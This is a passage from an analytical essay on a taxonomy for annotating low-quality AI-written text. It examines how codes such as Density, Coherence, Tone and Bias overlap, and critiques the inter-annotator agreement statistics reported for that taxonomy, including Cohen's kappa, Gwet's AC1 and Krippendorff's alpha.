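These two faults need opposite repairs. A one-sided account of an economic policy needs the other side, while a restaurant review that lists the dishes but never says whether the food was good needs a judgment. If a model receives many Bias codes, its developer can't tell from the count whether to make the model more or less opinionated. Two sub-codes, perhaps "one-sided" and "missing viewpoint", would solve this. Viewpoint could also count as a feature in QCET's sense, because the right amount depends on the text.

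The definition of Bias also changes within the study. Shaib and colleagues later had a language model write a reason for each span that people had marked, and gave it one-line definitions of the seven codes. They defined Bias as a "one-sided, over-general, or unnuanced claim" and no longer mentioned a missing viewpoint. If an annotator had marked a detached passage as Bias, the model would have had to explain what was one-sided about it.

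To check for Bias, an annotator can ask whether the genre calls for a viewpoint. A viewpoint belongs in a restaurant review but not in a bus timetable. Some texts don't have a clear genre. When a chatbot compares two washing machines, for example, one reader wants a recommendation and another wants the specifications. Even when the genre is clear, the annotator has to know what the text left out to judge whether a viewpoint is fair.

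In principle, Bias excludes dullness, but it is hard to separate from Tone. The Tone entry lists "missing perspective or point of view" and text that reads as if an outside observer wrote it, while the Bias entry lists a missing "rhetorical point of view" and content that seems detached. Two annotators could notice the same lack of opinion, and one could record it under Bias, as a defect of information quality, and the other under Tone, as a defect of style quality.

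### Structure

The name of this axis is misleading. An annotator who finds a text badly organized should choose Coherence, whose entry includes "poor sentence structure or organization". Structure covers only two things:

- Repetition is the overuse of words, phrases and stock transitions, including redundant statements that "add no new information".
- Templatedness is reliance on formulas, such as too many bullet points or one sentence pattern used again and again.

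All three annotators marked an article that describes a "secret" code beneath the sell-by date and later tells readers again where to find it.

Repetition is easily mistaken for low density, and a text that repeats a fact has both defects by definition. Templatedness, however, can be a fault of form only. In the guide's example, a researcher at Oxford, a scientist at Cambridge and an expert at Yale each get an identically built clause, but each clause could report a new finding. Belz and colleagues have separate criteria for redundancy of form, redundancy of content and the two together. They quote instructions from a 2005 summarization contest that range from repeated facts to writing "Bill Clinton" where "he" would do. The pronoun would make the summary smoother but no more informative. If the slop taxonomy also recorded repeated wording separately from repeated facts, the wording code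 would overlap much less with Density.

The suggested check is to compare the span with other passages in the same text and in other texts. Some patterns appear only across several texts. If a model starts every reply with the same phrase, someone who reads only one reply won't notice. Roongta and colleagues therefore had models complete each writing task up to ten times and compared the openings across attempts. They compared paragraph rhythm and stock phrases with human writing in the same broad medium. An annotator who works through one article at a time can't make either comparison. Repetition also takes up a lot of space within a single text. In one set of annotations from Shaib and colleagues, human Structure spans were on average more than twice as long as the spans for any other code.

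Comparison can also flag patterns that readers want. Recipe steps often begin with a verb, and a safety manual may repeat a warning on every page. The version of the guide in the researchers' prompts for language models gives "Mr. X, a Y-year-old Z" as an example of a template. Human reporters have long used that formula, and it identifies a person in a few words.

### Coherence

Coherence has a broad definition that covers badly built sentences, poor organization, inconsistencies in an argument or narrative, paragraphs that work poorly together, and any text that "requires significant effort to follow". That phrase could apply to a passage full of jargon, which also fits Word Complexity under Tone.

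The guide's definition of Coherence could also apply to a passage with too many facts. The guide has a code for too little information but none for too much, so an annotator who struggles with a crowded paragraph may well mark it for Coherence. If that happens often, dense passages will receive extra Coherence codes even where the sentences are in a sensible order.

Researchers also disagree about whether coherence belongs to style. The slop taxonomy puts it there, but QCET classes it as content. The slop guide's entry for coherence includes both run-on sentences, which are faults of form, and contradictions, which are faults of content, so any comparison of style with information that uses the Coherence code mixes the two kinds of fault.

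Reordering the sentences is one way to check whether a text's defect is one of coherence. The disordered kettle answer improves a great deal when the mixture comes first and the rinsing last, so its defect is one of coherence. But the check fails on the guide's own example, which moves from climate change to polar bears being mammals, then to ice cream, Arctic ice and winter sports, because no order makes those five sentences coherent. The remark about mammals doesn't belong with the others, so the example also lacks internal relevance. In texts without a query, annotators will probably confuse Coherence with Relevance more often than with any other axis.

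Reordering can't supply a missing step in an argument or repair a single tangled sentence. Belz and colleagues treat cohesiveness, which includes connecting words and clear pronouns, as necessary for coherence but not sufficient. For example, a text could use "therefore" in all the right places and still reach a conclusion that doesn't follow.

Plain errors of fact are not coherence defects. An article that consistently dates the first modern Olympics to 1906 is wrong but easy to follow. If it gives 1896 in one paragraph and 1906 in another, it has both a factual error and a coherence defect.

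### Tone

Tone has four sub-codes, and one of them is also called Tone:

- Fluency means natural language. The guide's example says that "the earthen area that formerly held the puddle was now dry", when most people would say the puddle had dried up.
- Verbosity is excessive wordiness, including flowery description.
- Word Complexity covers needless jargon, buzzwords and rare words. The example is a sentence about phenolic compounds in a general gardening article.
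- Tone in the narrow sense covers a generic voice, a missing point of view, the wrong level of formality and overconfidence.

Ordinary grammatical mistakes have no clear place here, since the Fluency entry concerns sentences that are correct but still sound wrong.

The check for Tone is to reword the span and keep the content fixed. If the gardening article said that some plants contain chemicals that protect them from microbes, the fault would be gone and most of the information would remain. The check doesn't work for every sub-code. Rewording a Verbosity span puts the same facts in fewer words, so it also improves density. Rewording also doesn't help when a good sentence is in the wrong place. Belz and colleagues point out that a native speaker could ask whether someone's bank account is overdrawn, but not in the middle of giving cooking instructions.

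Overconfidence is the hardest case for this check because changing "this will cure your cold" to "this may help your cold" alters the claim. The guide says that Tone "can have a relationship with factuality" but doesn't elaborate. One reasonable boundary would be to use Factuality when the claim is wrong, and Tone when the claim may be right but is stated with more certainty than its evidence supports.

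In practice, Tone probably borders more of the other axes than any other axis does. It borders Density at wordiness, Bias at missing viewpoints and Factuality at overconfidence. Shaib and colleagues illustrate Tone with a passage that calls "witch" not just a word but an archetype and discusses the appeal of its uncertain meaning. They report that annotators marked it for coherence and fluency, which is plausible because a reader could object to its inflated phrasing or its unclear claims.

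The LAMP conversion adds to the overlap. Chakrabarty and colleagues include unclear pronoun references under awkward phrasing, which Shaib and colleagues converted to Tone. But such references also make a text hard to follow. If a LAMP editor had marked the "it" in the disordered kettle answer, the conversion would make it a Tone defect, though most readers of the slop guide would choose Coherence.

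The version of the guide printed for the models that had to find slop spans has entries for the other ten codes but none for Verbosity. A model following it would have little choice but to treat a wordy passage as low density, whereas a human annotator could choose between Density and Tone.

### A worked example

The following answer to "How can I improve my marathon time?" is invented, and its defects are deliberate.

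> The marathon has been an Olympic event since 1896. Improving your time depends on many factors, each of which plays a part. Do one long run a week to build endurance. Do one tempo run a week to raise your cruising speed. Do one hill session a week to strengthen your legs. Halve it two weeks before the race. Build up your weekly mileage slowly. Carbon-plated shoes can save you minutes, so every runner should buy a pair. The course is 24.2 miles long, so practice eating on the move. Carbohydrate ingestion should be effectuated at thirty-minute intervals. Eating during the race matters, so remember to eat during the race. Follow this plan and you will run your best time ever.

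An annotator could reasonably mark nine spans:

| Span | Code | Fault |
|---|---|---|
| "The marathon has been an Olympic event since 1896." | Relevance | True and specific, but no help with a faster time |
| "Improving your time depends on many factors, each of which plays a part." | Density | Names none of the factors |
| The three sentences beginning "Do one" | Structure (Templatedness) | One sentence pattern used three times |
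| "Halve it two weeks before the race." | Coherence | "It" means the weekly mileage, which comes up only in the next sentence |
| "so every runner should buy a pair" | Bias | Gives the benefit of the shoes and ignores their cost |
| "24.2 miles" | Factuality | The distance is 26.2 miles |
| "Carbohydrate ingestion should be effectuated at thirty-minute intervals." | Tone (Word Complexity) | Needlessly difficult words for "eat some carbohydrate every half hour" |
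| "Eating during the race matters, so remember to eat during the race." | Structure (Repetition) and Density | Repeats its own words and adds no advice |
| "Follow this plan and you will run your best time ever." | Tone (overconfidence) and Factuality | Promises a result that no plan can guarantee |

Most of the checks work well here. The first sentence would be useful to someone who asked about the history of the race, and the second could be cut without losing anything. Swapping the sentence about halving with the one after it makes both clear. The Structure code on the training sessions is the most doubtful, because a runner copying them into a calendar may like that they all have the same form.

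The sentence about eating repeats itself and adds nothing to the advice in the previous two sentences. Both codes are justified because an editor can fix either fault without fixing the other. "Fueling matters, so remember to have something" removes the repetition but still adds nothing new. "Eating during the race matters, so take two gels during the race" is still repetitive, though it adds a fact.

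The promise at the end, by contrast, has a single fault that fits two codes, overconfidence and unsupported claim. If it is changed to "This plan should help you run faster", neither code applies. Softening only the tone, as in "runners who follow this plan always set a personal best, in our modest experience", leaves the promise overconfident. If evidence supported the promise, it wouldn't be overconfident. Counting the fault under both style and information would make the answer seem worse than it is.

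The same comparison could help with other spans that seem to need two codes. The annotator has good reason to use both if an editor can repair either fault without repairing the other. If every repair fixes both, the two codes probably name the same fault. This won't resolve every dispute, because a skilled editor can sometimes find a separate repair that an annotator would miss.

### How genre changes the verdict

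Some of these verdicts depend on what kind of text the reader has in front of them. Take two invented sentences about a film:

> The film lasts 130 minutes and follows two brothers who inherit a vineyard. Viewers have praised the photography and criticized the ending.

A description of a film that gives no opinion is fine in a news report about a film festival, but it is a defect in a review, because the critic has watched the whole film and not judged it. A review needs sentences like "the ending throws away everything the first hour achieved", which would be one-sided in a news report. Both defects would receive the code Bias.

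An annotator could also mark the neutral review for Tone, since it lacks a point of view. The rewording check does help here. Rewording can't supply an opinion that the critic hasn't given, which favors Bias. If the critic had written "the concluding portion exhibits deficiencies", the defect would be one of Tone, because the opinion would be there and only the wording would need to change.

The right density also depends on genre. Chakrabarty and colleagues treat information as redundant exposition if the reader could infer it, following the fiction writer's rule to "show, don't tell". A novelist can let readers work out that a character unplugged the kettle before scrubbing it, but a kettle manual should include that step, even though most people would think of it.

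Wikipedia editors also judge text by what an encyclopedia needs, such as citations, which few readers would miss in a travel blog. Morgenstern and colleagues list 16 labels that concern the quality of the content, including "puffery", "vague generalizations" and "long tracts of text with few citations". They classify all 16 as pragmatic infelicities, meaning language that doesn't suit its setting.

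Annotators need some knowledge of a text's purpose and audience to apply any code except Factuality, so it helps if they agree on these before marking spans. Genre also affects comparisons between models. Roongta and colleagues collected 19,928 texts from 112 writing tasks in four domains and found that the ranking of their 18 models changed with the domain.

Chatbot answers are the hardest to assign to a genre, because the same program writes in all of them. The question is often the best guide. Two sentences about the vineyard and the two brothers will probably satisfy someone who asks what a film is about, but they would fail someone who asks whether it's worth seeing, because that person has asked for an opinion.

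## Annotating texts and measuring agreement between annotators

A definition of density isn't yet a measurement if two careful readers apply it to the same article and mark different passages. To check for this, Shaib and colleagues had three editors mark the same 55 texts. For two of the editors, agreement on Density is 0.94 by one coefficient and only 0.37 by another, where 1 means perfect agreement on both. The values differ mostly because the coefficients give different amounts of credit for texts that neither editor marked.

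### How the editors worked

The five copy-editors in the pilot were hired through Upwork, a freelance marketplace, and earned $35 to $45 an hour. They spent 10 to 15 minutes on an article, which averaged 871 words, and 4 to 7 minutes on an answer to a search query, even though these averaged only 55 words. One reading of one article cost roughly $6 to $11, so a large sample with several readers per text gets expensive.

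Shaib and colleagues kept three of the five annotators for the main round, based on the quality of their pilot work and their availability. Each read 71 articles and 41 answers. All three read the same 45 articles and 10 answers, so their agreement can be measured only on those 55 texts.

For each text, the annotator followed four steps:

1. Read the whole text.
2. Decide whether it is slop, yes or no.
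3. Highlight the defective spans and give each one or more codes.
4. Rate how annoying the fault is, from 1 (needs a complete rewrite) to 5 (minor).

Annotators gave their verdict first, so they couldn't reach it by counting their own marks. However, someone who has just called a text slop may look harder for faults in it. The guide is also unclear about what to do after a "no". Its third step begins "If yes", but according to a note below, parts of a text can be slop even when the whole is not.

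The guide also tells annotators to code "the most significant issues rather than tagging everything possible", and to choose the code that best captures the core problem when in doubt. This affects every agreement figure, because an annotator may omit the Density code either after finding no padding or after finding some and judging the article's bad structure to be worse. An agreement coefficient counts both cases as a judgment that the article has no density defect.

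After three rounds of calibration, in which they discussed how to apply the codes, the annotators still marked very different amounts of text. Annotator 2 averaged 3.7 spans per article and annotator 3 averaged 12.6. On the short answers, averages ranged from 1.1 to 3.0 spans. Across both, annotator 3 highlighted about 175 tokens per text and annotator 2 about 41.

### Cohen's kappa

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of documents on which two annotators make the same decision. It overstates agreement when annotators rarely use a code. If each of them marks one document in twenty for Bias, they will agree on at least 90 percent of documents, even if they never mark the same document.

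Cohen's kappa, the most common correction, compares the observed agreement with the agreement that chance would produce:

> kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more than chance, and a negative value means less than chance. Chance agreement depends on how often each annotator uses the code. In a worked example from AgreeStat's *Agreement Coefficients for Nominal Ratings*, a textbook chapter, two raters each sort 100 subjects into two categories. They both choose category 1 for 35 subjects and category 2 for 40, so the observed agreement is 0.75. One rater uses category 1 for 55 percent of subjects and the other for 40 percent. If they chose at random at those rates, they would both pick category 1 in 0.55 × 0.40 = 22 percent of cases and category 2 in 0.45 × 0.60 = 27 percent, so chance agreement is 0.49.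 Kappa is then (0.75 − 0.49) / (1 − 0.49), or about 0.51.

When a category is very rare or very common, kappa can be close to zero even if the annotators agree on nearly every document. This happens because chance agreement is so high that a few disagreements can lower kappa sharply. James (2026) calls this the kappa paradox in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to agreement measures.

### Gwet's AC1

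The statistician Kilem Gwet proposed AC1 partly to avoid that paradox. It uses the same formula as kappa but a different chance term, 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of documents that each annotator marks, averaged over the two annotators. For the 100 subjects above, p is 0.475, the chance term is 0.499 and AC1 is 0.50, almost the same as kappa.

Kappa and AC1 diverge when a code is rare. If each annotator marks 5 percent of documents, chance agreement is 0.905 for kappa but only 0.095 for AC1. AC1 therefore counts nearly all the agreement on documents that neither annotator marked as agreement beyond chance, while kappa counts almost none of it.

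There are arguments for both kappa and AC1. AgreeStat's chapter argues that kappa's chance term is a probability of agreement only if the raters' decisions are independent, which they shouldn't be when both raters judge the same subject. In *Multi-Label Agreement*, Menzner and Leidner (2026) simulated annotators who ignored the documents and applied each label at random 20 percent of the time. AC1 averaged 0.53 for these annotators, while a close relative of kappa was −0.01. Menzner and Leidner conclude only that zero means something different in each coefficient, not that either is wrong.

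The simulation still casts doubt on a threshold used in the slop study. In the first version of their paper, from September 2025, Shaib and colleagues treat an AC1 above 0.5 as a sign of "dependable annotation", but annotators marking at random could pass that test if the code were rare enough.

### Krippendorff's alpha with MASI distance

Kappa and AC1 take one code at a time. An annotator who gives an article both Coherence and Tone partly agrees with one who gives it only Tone, and Krippendorff's alpha can record this. It works with disagreement:

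> alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement)

The researcher chooses how to measure the distance between two annotations. Shaib and colleagues used MASI, a measure for comparing sets of labels. MASI is the number of codes both annotators used, divided by the number at least one used, multiplied by a factor. The factor is 1 if the sets are identical, 2/3 if one contains the other, 1/3 if they overlap but each has a code the other lacks, and 0 if they share nothing. The distance is 1 minus MASI.

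An invented example with three articles and the three style codes shows how it works:

| Article | Annotator A | Annotator B | MASI distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tone | Tone | 0 |
| 2 | Coherence, Tone | Tone | 0.67 |
| 3 | Structure | Structure | 0 |

In the second article, the annotators share one of the two codes they used, which gives a factor of 1/2, and one set contains the other, which gives a factor of 2/3. The similarity is therefore 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3, and the distance is 2/3. The average distance over the three articles is 0.22. To calculate the expected disagreement, the researcher pairs each of the six annotations with every other one, regardless of article. The average distance over those 15 pairs is 0.67, so alpha is 1 − 0.22/0.67 = 0.67.

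On the news articles, Shaib and colleagues report an alpha of 0.34 for information utility, 0.45 for information quality and 0.34 for style quality. They place these values in a "moderate-to-challenging" band from 0.10 to 0.50, citing *Establishing Annotation Quality in Multi-Label Annotations* (Marchal, Scholman and colleagues, 2022). That paper contains no such band and doesn't use MASI. James warns against fixed bands because different coefficients can give quite different values for the same annotators.

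### Density and Coherence, document by document

In the revised version of their paper (2026), Shaib and colleagues report an AC1 of 0.94, a kappa of 0.37 and a prevalence of 7.3 percent for annotators 1 and 2 on Density. Prevalence here is the share of documents in which at least one of the annotators used the code, so 7.3 percent is 4 of the 55 documents. With so few marks, one can work backward to the number of documents in each group. The counts below are reconstructions, chosen because they reproduce the printed figures for each code.

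| | Density | Coherence |
|---|---|---|
| Both annotators marked it | 1 | 2 |
| Only one marked it | 3 | 8 |
| Neither marked it | 51 | 45 |
| Observed agreement | 0.945 | 0.855 |
| Chance agreement for kappa | 0.913 | 0.805 |
| Kappa | 0.37 | 0.25 |
| Chance agreement for AC1 | 0.087 | 0.194 |
| AC1 | 0.94 | 0.82 |

On Density, one annotator marked three documents and the other marked two, with one document in common. The AC1 of 0.94 comes almost entirely from the 51 documents that neither marked. If they had marked no documents in common, AC1 would still have been 0.90. Coherence has the same problem to a lesser degree, since its AC1 would have been 0.73 instead of 0.82 with no documents in common.

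Kappa isn't a much better guide here. If each annotator had marked as many documents as they did, but with one more in common, kappa for Density would have risen from 0.37 to 0.79. With none in common, it would have been −0.05. A figure that depends so heavily on one document mainly shows that the sample contains too few marks. James recommends publishing confidence intervals with agreement figures for this kind of reason, and the interval here would be very wide.

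Giving credit for joint absences is reasonable if the annotators really considered each label. Menzner and Leidner give the example of engineers who inspect an aircraft with a checklist of possible defects. Most boxes should stay empty, and two engineers who both leave a box empty have agreed on something useful. In their opposite example, viewers may argue about whether a drawing shows a duck or a rabbit, but they all agree that it isn't a horse. Adding more animals to the list would raise their agreement without making them any better at the task. An editor told to code only the most significant issues probably didn't consider all seven codes for every article, so the slop annotations seem closer to the duck and rabbit example than to the checklist.

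Annotator 3 used the Density and Coherence codes far more often than the other two. In the reconstruction, annotator 3 marked Density in 26 of the 55 documents, annotator 1 in 3 and annotator 2 in 2. For Coherence the counts are 23, 5 and 7, in the same order. The annotators therefore disagree about density mainly over how much padding an article can contain before an editor objects, which makes it hard to tell whether they had the same fault in mind.

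The news articles offer a little evidence on that point. In the reconstructed counts for Density, annotator 3 marked both of the articles that annotator 2 marked and two of the three that annotator 1 marked. This would be expected if all three noticed the same padding and annotator 3 tolerated less of it, but five marks are too few to establish that. For Coherence, annotator 3 marked three of the six articles that annotator 2 marked, which is no more than would be expected by chance, since annotator 3 marked about half of all the articles.

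The yes-or-no verdict on whether a text is slop gives a useful comparison, because "yes" wasn't rare. On average the annotators called 34 percent of the articles slop. Their agreement on the news articles was poor by either coefficient:

| Pair | Kappa | AC1 |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators 1 and 2 | −0.15 | 0.12 |
| Annotators 1 and 3 | 0.29 | 0.42 |
| Annotators 2 and 3 | 0.06 | 0.28 |

Shaib and colleagues attribute the low kappas to the low prevalence of slop. But a prevalence of 34 percent is only a mild imbalance, and it can't explain a negative kappa. Together, the two figures for annotators 1 and 2 imply that they gave the same verdict on only about half of the articles, roughly as often as if both had guessed at random. Shaib and colleagues describe this same pair as having "consistently strong agreement" on the codes. The two editors seem to agree about codes mainly because they seldom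 use them, whereas they had to give a verdict on every text.

### Which codes are the hard ones?

The two versions of the paper differ on which codes are hardest to apply. In the first version, Shaib and colleagues call Coherence, Density and Relevance "cognitively demanding constructs" and advise caution in using them. In the revised version, they name Relevance, Structure and Tone instead. The first version's figures cover only the news articles, and the revised version labels them that way. The revised version's main figures cover all 55 documents.

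| Code | AC1, news only | Kappa, news only | AC1, all 55 documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Density | 0.45 | 0.16 | 0.55 |
| Coherence | 0.39 | 0.13 | 0.51 |
| Relevance | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.24 |
| Structure | 0.51 | 0.11 | 0.15 |
| Tone | 0.20 | −0.11 | 0.24 |

The AC1 values for Density and Coherence rise above 0.5 in the last column, but the annotators didn't agree any better about any of the articles. Every prevalence in the news table is a multiple of 1/44, so the table seems to cover 44 of the 45 shared articles. The larger set therefore adds 11 documents, mostly short answers. If the marks on the articles stayed the same, nine of those 11 documents have no Density code and nine have no Coherence code. Adding the 11 documents to the reconstructed counts reproduces the higher AC1 values exactly. A 55-word answer has little room for padding or a confused argument, so it's not surprising that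 the annotators rarely marked either defect.

Kappa didn't improve in the same way. For annotators 1 and 2, it stayed at 0.37 on Density and fell from 0.33 to 0.25 on Coherence, because each marked one extra document that the other didn't mark.

Menzner and Leidner found that unused labels have a similar effect. In their example, three annotators labeled four news sentences using a list of 31 kinds of bias, 20 of which they never used. AC1 was 0.90 with the full list but 0.65 without the unused labels, while the kappa-related measure was 0.23 both times.

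The added documents can't explain why the AC1 for Structure fell from 0.51 to 0.15. Even if the annotators had disagreed on every one of them, it would have fallen only to about 0.3. Two of the first version's tables also conflict on this code. In one, annotator 1 or annotator 3 used Structure in 79.5 percent of the articles, but in the other, only 52.3 percent of the articles have the code from any of the three annotators. In the revised version, two of the pairwise AC1 values for Factuality, 0.17 and 0.30, are too low to be possible at the prevalences printed beside them. Any ranking of the codes based on these tables should be treated with considerable caution.

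Even the first version's figures didn't support the claim that coherence and density are the hard ones. Tone had the lowest AC1 in that table, but Shaib and colleagues left it out of the list of demanding constructs. They called Factuality (0.76), Bias (0.67) and Structure (0.51) dependable, but Factuality and Bias were also the two least used codes. Apart from Tone, the order of the codes by AC1 is exactly the reverse of their order by prevalence, which runs from 29.5 percent for Factuality to 68.2 percent for Relevance, so much of the apparent dependability may just reflect how rarely the codes were used.

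Kappa is below 0.25 for every code in both versions, so it gives no reason to single out any two codes as difficult. The evidence that a code is easier is strongest for Factuality. On the news articles, annotators 1 and 2 had a kappa of 0.61 for Factuality, which is consistent with both marking 4 of the 8 articles that at least one of them marked. The corresponding counts are 2 of 8 for Coherence and 1 of 4 for Density. But annotator 3's kappa for Factuality was only 0.04 with each of the other two annotators.

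Even the low kappas may overstate agreement. Shaib and colleagues write that they used Fleiss's kappa for three-way agreement, which pools the annotators' marks before calculating chance agreement. But the 0.16 for Density is the average of the three pairs' values (0.37, 0.03 and 0.08). Fleiss's kappa on the reconstructed counts would be about −0.06. It is negative because pooling assumes the three annotators marked at a common rate, which they clearly did not.

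So the agreement data don't show that readers can judge density and coherence reliably, or that they find them harder to judge than tone or structure. A better test would use articles with plenty of padding and confusion, and report how often two annotators mark the same articles as padded or confused.

### Agreement on where the faults are

Annotators might disagree about codes but still object to the same sentences. Shaib and colleagues tested this with span precision, which is the share of one annotator's highlighted text that another annotator also highlighted, regardless of the codes they chose. In the revised version, span precision is 0.80 for annotators 1 and 2, 0.64 for annotators 1 and 3, and 0.67 for annotators 2 and 3. Shaib and colleagues interpret these values, which are much higher than the kappas for the codes, as moderate to high agreement.

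The printed formula can't be the one the paper used. It divides the union of the two annotators' highlights by the first annotator's highlights, which can never give a result below 1 because the union includes everything the first annotator highlighted. The numerator should presumably be the intersection, the text that both annotators highlighted.

A bigger problem is that the score is 1.0 whenever neither annotator highlighted anything. In the first version, Shaib and colleagues describe comparing articles paragraph by paragraph, and in most articles many paragraphs will have no marks. Suppose two annotators both leave 14 of an article's 20 paragraphs blank, and in each of the other six, half of the first annotator's highlights match the second's. The blank paragraphs raise the average score from 0.5 to (14 × 1.0 + 6 × 0.5) / 20 = 0.85.

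The scores across the pairs are consistent with this. Annotators 1 and 2 have the highest score, even though each should overlap more easily with annotator 3, who highlighted the most text. Annotators 1 and 2 highlighted the least and probably left the most passages blank together.

Span precision also depends on whose spans are being scored. If annotator 2 marks a single phrase and annotator 3 marks the entire paragraph around it, annotator 2's precision is perfect and annotator 3's is close to zero. James describes two measures that avoid this problem. An F1 score combines the overlap in both directions, while gamma compares the position and label of each span and corrects for chance. Until someone calculates one of these on the slop annotations, it is plausible but not established that the editors agreed more about where the faults were than about what kind they were.

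### Why agreement falls as labels multiply

Shaib and colleagues attribute part of the disagreement to the difficulty of annotating with several labels. They cite Marchal and colleagues for the claim that agreement drops as the number of labels and the share of texts with two labels increase. That is correct if "number of labels" means how many each text receives, but agreement rises as the list of available labels gets longer.

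Marchal and colleagues count two annotators as agreeing if they share at least one label. Suppose annotators choose at random from five categories. If each picks one, they match 20 percent of the time. If each picks two, they share at least one 70 percent of the time, because only 3 of the 10 possible pairs contain neither of the first annotator's choices.

Chance agreement is therefore much higher with double labels, so the same observed agreement gives a lower adjusted agreement. If annotators overlap on 75 percent of items, the adjusted agreement is 0.69 with single labels but only (0.75 − 0.70) / (1 − 0.70) = 0.17 when every item has two. In the simulations, annotators who always gave two labels had to overlap on 90 percent of items to do about as well as single-label annotators who matched on 75 percent. With ten categories instead of five, two random pairs of labels overlap in only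 38 percent of cases, and the adjusted agreement for 75 percent overlap rises from 0.17 to 0.60.

The slop annotations give each text many labels drawn from short lists of codes. An article with a dozen marked spans could easily collect most of the seven codes. The information utility theme has only two codes, Density and Relevance, so an annotator who uses both on an article is certain to overlap with anyone who uses either. Such an overlap is almost no evidence that they noticed the same faults.

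Marchal and colleagues also had two expert coders who differed in how many labels they gave. The coders judged how each of 884 short continuations was connected to the sentence before it, using 19 categories and up to two labels per item. Despite having the same instructions, one gave two labels in 11.4 percent of cases and the other in 65.5 percent. They had a label in common for 79 percent of the items, or 0.68 after correction for chance. The corrected figure was 0.50 when labels that only one coder had given were also counted. The experts mostly agreed on one good label for each item and disagreed about when to add another. The slop annotators may have done the same, but the document-level coefficients can't show this because they treat the main fault in an article and a minor extra one alike.

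### Error or a real difference between readers

Low agreement is often a reason to rewrite the guide or train the annotators further. That helps if they have misunderstood something, but not if they understand the definition and a passage affects them differently.

Marchal and colleagues separate uncertainty, where an annotator doesn't know which label is correct, from ambiguity, where more than one is correct. They give the example "Ryan was decorating the Christmas tree. He was hanging the baubles." The second sentence can specify what Ryan was doing or explain how he did it. If both readings are equally natural, two annotators who may each choose only one will agree half the time, although neither has made a mistake.

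Disagreements about factuality are the most likely to come from annotator error. Whether Michael Oppenheimer compared climate change to steroids is a matter of fact, and an annotator who left the quotation unmarked may not have looked it up. More time and a rule on which claims to check would help.

Coherence, however, belongs to the reader's mental picture of a text and not to the text itself, on a view that Marchal and colleagues draw on. Someone who has descaled many kettles can fill in a missing step without noticing the gap, while a beginner gets stuck, and both can accurately report how coherent they found the instructions. Density also depends on the reader, since a sentence that adds nothing for an expert may be new to someone else. Annotators can still make mistakes on these axes, for example because they are tired or forget that the guide puts disorganized text under Coherence and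 not under Structure.

Researchers could separate noise from differences in standards by giving annotators some of the same texts again a few weeks later. If annotator 3 marks different articles for Density the second time, much of the disagreement is noise. If the marks are nearly the same, annotator 3 has a stable standard that the others don't share. Researchers could also show annotators a colleague's marks. An annotator who agrees with a mark had overlooked the defect, while one who can explain why the passage is fine has a different opinion.

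Shaib and colleagues had the annotators discuss their differences and attributed these to editing style. If that's right, more calibration would mostly teach the editors to imitate one another. Agreement would rise, but the annotations would no longer show that one professional objects to padding in nearly half of the texts and two others hardly ever do. James recommends treating such disagreement as information worth keeping, as do Menzner and Leidner.

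Differences this large between annotators also affect any result based on pooled marks. All three annotators read the same number of texts, but annotator 3 marked more than half of the spans. A model trained on all the spans would learn mostly what annotator 3 dislikes, and a count of the codes to find the most common defects in AI writing would largely reflect that editor's habits.

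## Testing whether coherence, density and relevance are separate

Agreement coefficients can't show whether two axes are separate. Suppose an annotation guide had one code for "padding" and another for "waffle". Careful annotators might agree almost perfectly on both, but an editor would learn nothing new from the second. Annotators can also disagree about axes that are distinct. The slop annotators differed in how much padding they tolerated, for example, but that has no bearing on whether density and coherence are the same quality. To find out, researchers have to compare the axes with each other.

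### Counting which codes replace each other

The most direct test would use spans that several people have coded. If two codes name one quality, annotators who mark the same sentence should use them interchangeably. A researcher could take every span that two annotators both marked and count the codes they chose. In this invented example, the first annotator used each of three codes on 60 spans:

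| First annotator's code | Second chose Density | Second chose Relevance | Second chose Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Density | 30 | 24 | 6 |
| Relevance | 24 | 30 | 6 |
| Coherence | 6 | 6 | 48 |

These annotators can tell Coherence from the other two codes but can hardly tell Density from Relevance. When the first annotator codes a span as Density, the second does the same only half the time. Merging Density and Relevance would raise agreement on those spans to 90 percent, which would be a good reason to merge them.

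Shaib and colleagues don't publish a table like this, and their agreement figures can't replace one because they measure span overlap and agreement on codes separately. If one annotator uses Density in an article and another uses Coherence, the article counts as a disagreement on both codes, whether they marked the same sentence or sentences ten paragraphs apart.

Someone with the raw annotations could build the table from the texts that all three annotators read. The table would have to allow for spans with several codes, and it would provide limited evidence because nearly every Density span would come from annotator 3.

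### Comparing correlations between raters

When people give scores instead of codes, researchers can use a multitrait-multimethod table, which the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske introduced in 1959. The "traits" are the axes and the "methods" are the raters. The table lists the correlation between every pair of sets of scores. A correlation of 1 means that two sets rise and fall together exactly, and 0 means they are unrelated.

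The table can reveal a halo effect, in which a rater's overall impression, or their rating on one axis, influences their ratings on other axes. The psychologist Edward Thorndike described it in 1920, after finding that army officers' ratings of their men's intelligence, physique and leadership were too strongly correlated to be believable. Similarly, a reader annoyed by the padded kettle answer may mark it down for coherence, even though its sentences are in a sensible order.

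Suppose two readers score a set of texts for density and coherence. These invented correlations show three results they could get:

| Correlation between | Separate axes | Halo | One quality, two names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two readers' scores on the same axis | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| One reader's density and coherence scores | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| One reader's density scores and the other's coherence scores | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.75 |

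The last row is useful because it helps distinguish halo from a real overlap between density and coherence. In its simplest form, halo is specific to one reader. If the first reader hates padding and the second doesn't mind it, the first reader's irritation will link their own density and coherence scores but won't affect the second reader's coherence scores. If density and coherence are really one quality, the two scores will be linked just as strongly when they come from different readers.

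The last column could also mean that density and coherence are different qualities that nearly always occur together in the texts the readers saw. If every padded text in the sample were also badly organized, two readers who understood the difference would still produce correlations like these. The table can therefore show that halo is an unlikely explanation, but not whether density and coherence are one quality or two that vary together.

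### The SummEval ratings

Researchers have reanalyzed one set of ratings in this way. Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues (2020), in *SummEval*, collected machine-written summaries of 100 news articles. Three experts, all of whom had written about summarization research, and five crowd workers rated each summary from 1 to 5 on four axes:

- Coherence is the collective quality of the sentences, which should build on one another and not form "a heap of related information".
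- Consistency is whether the summary's facts match those in the article.
- Fluency is the quality of the individual sentences.
- Relevance is the selection of important content from the article.

SummEval has no density axis, but it instructed raters to penalize redundancy and excess information under relevance. Its relevance score therefore combines much of the slop taxonomy's Relevance with part of its Density, so the ratings can't show how those two relate.

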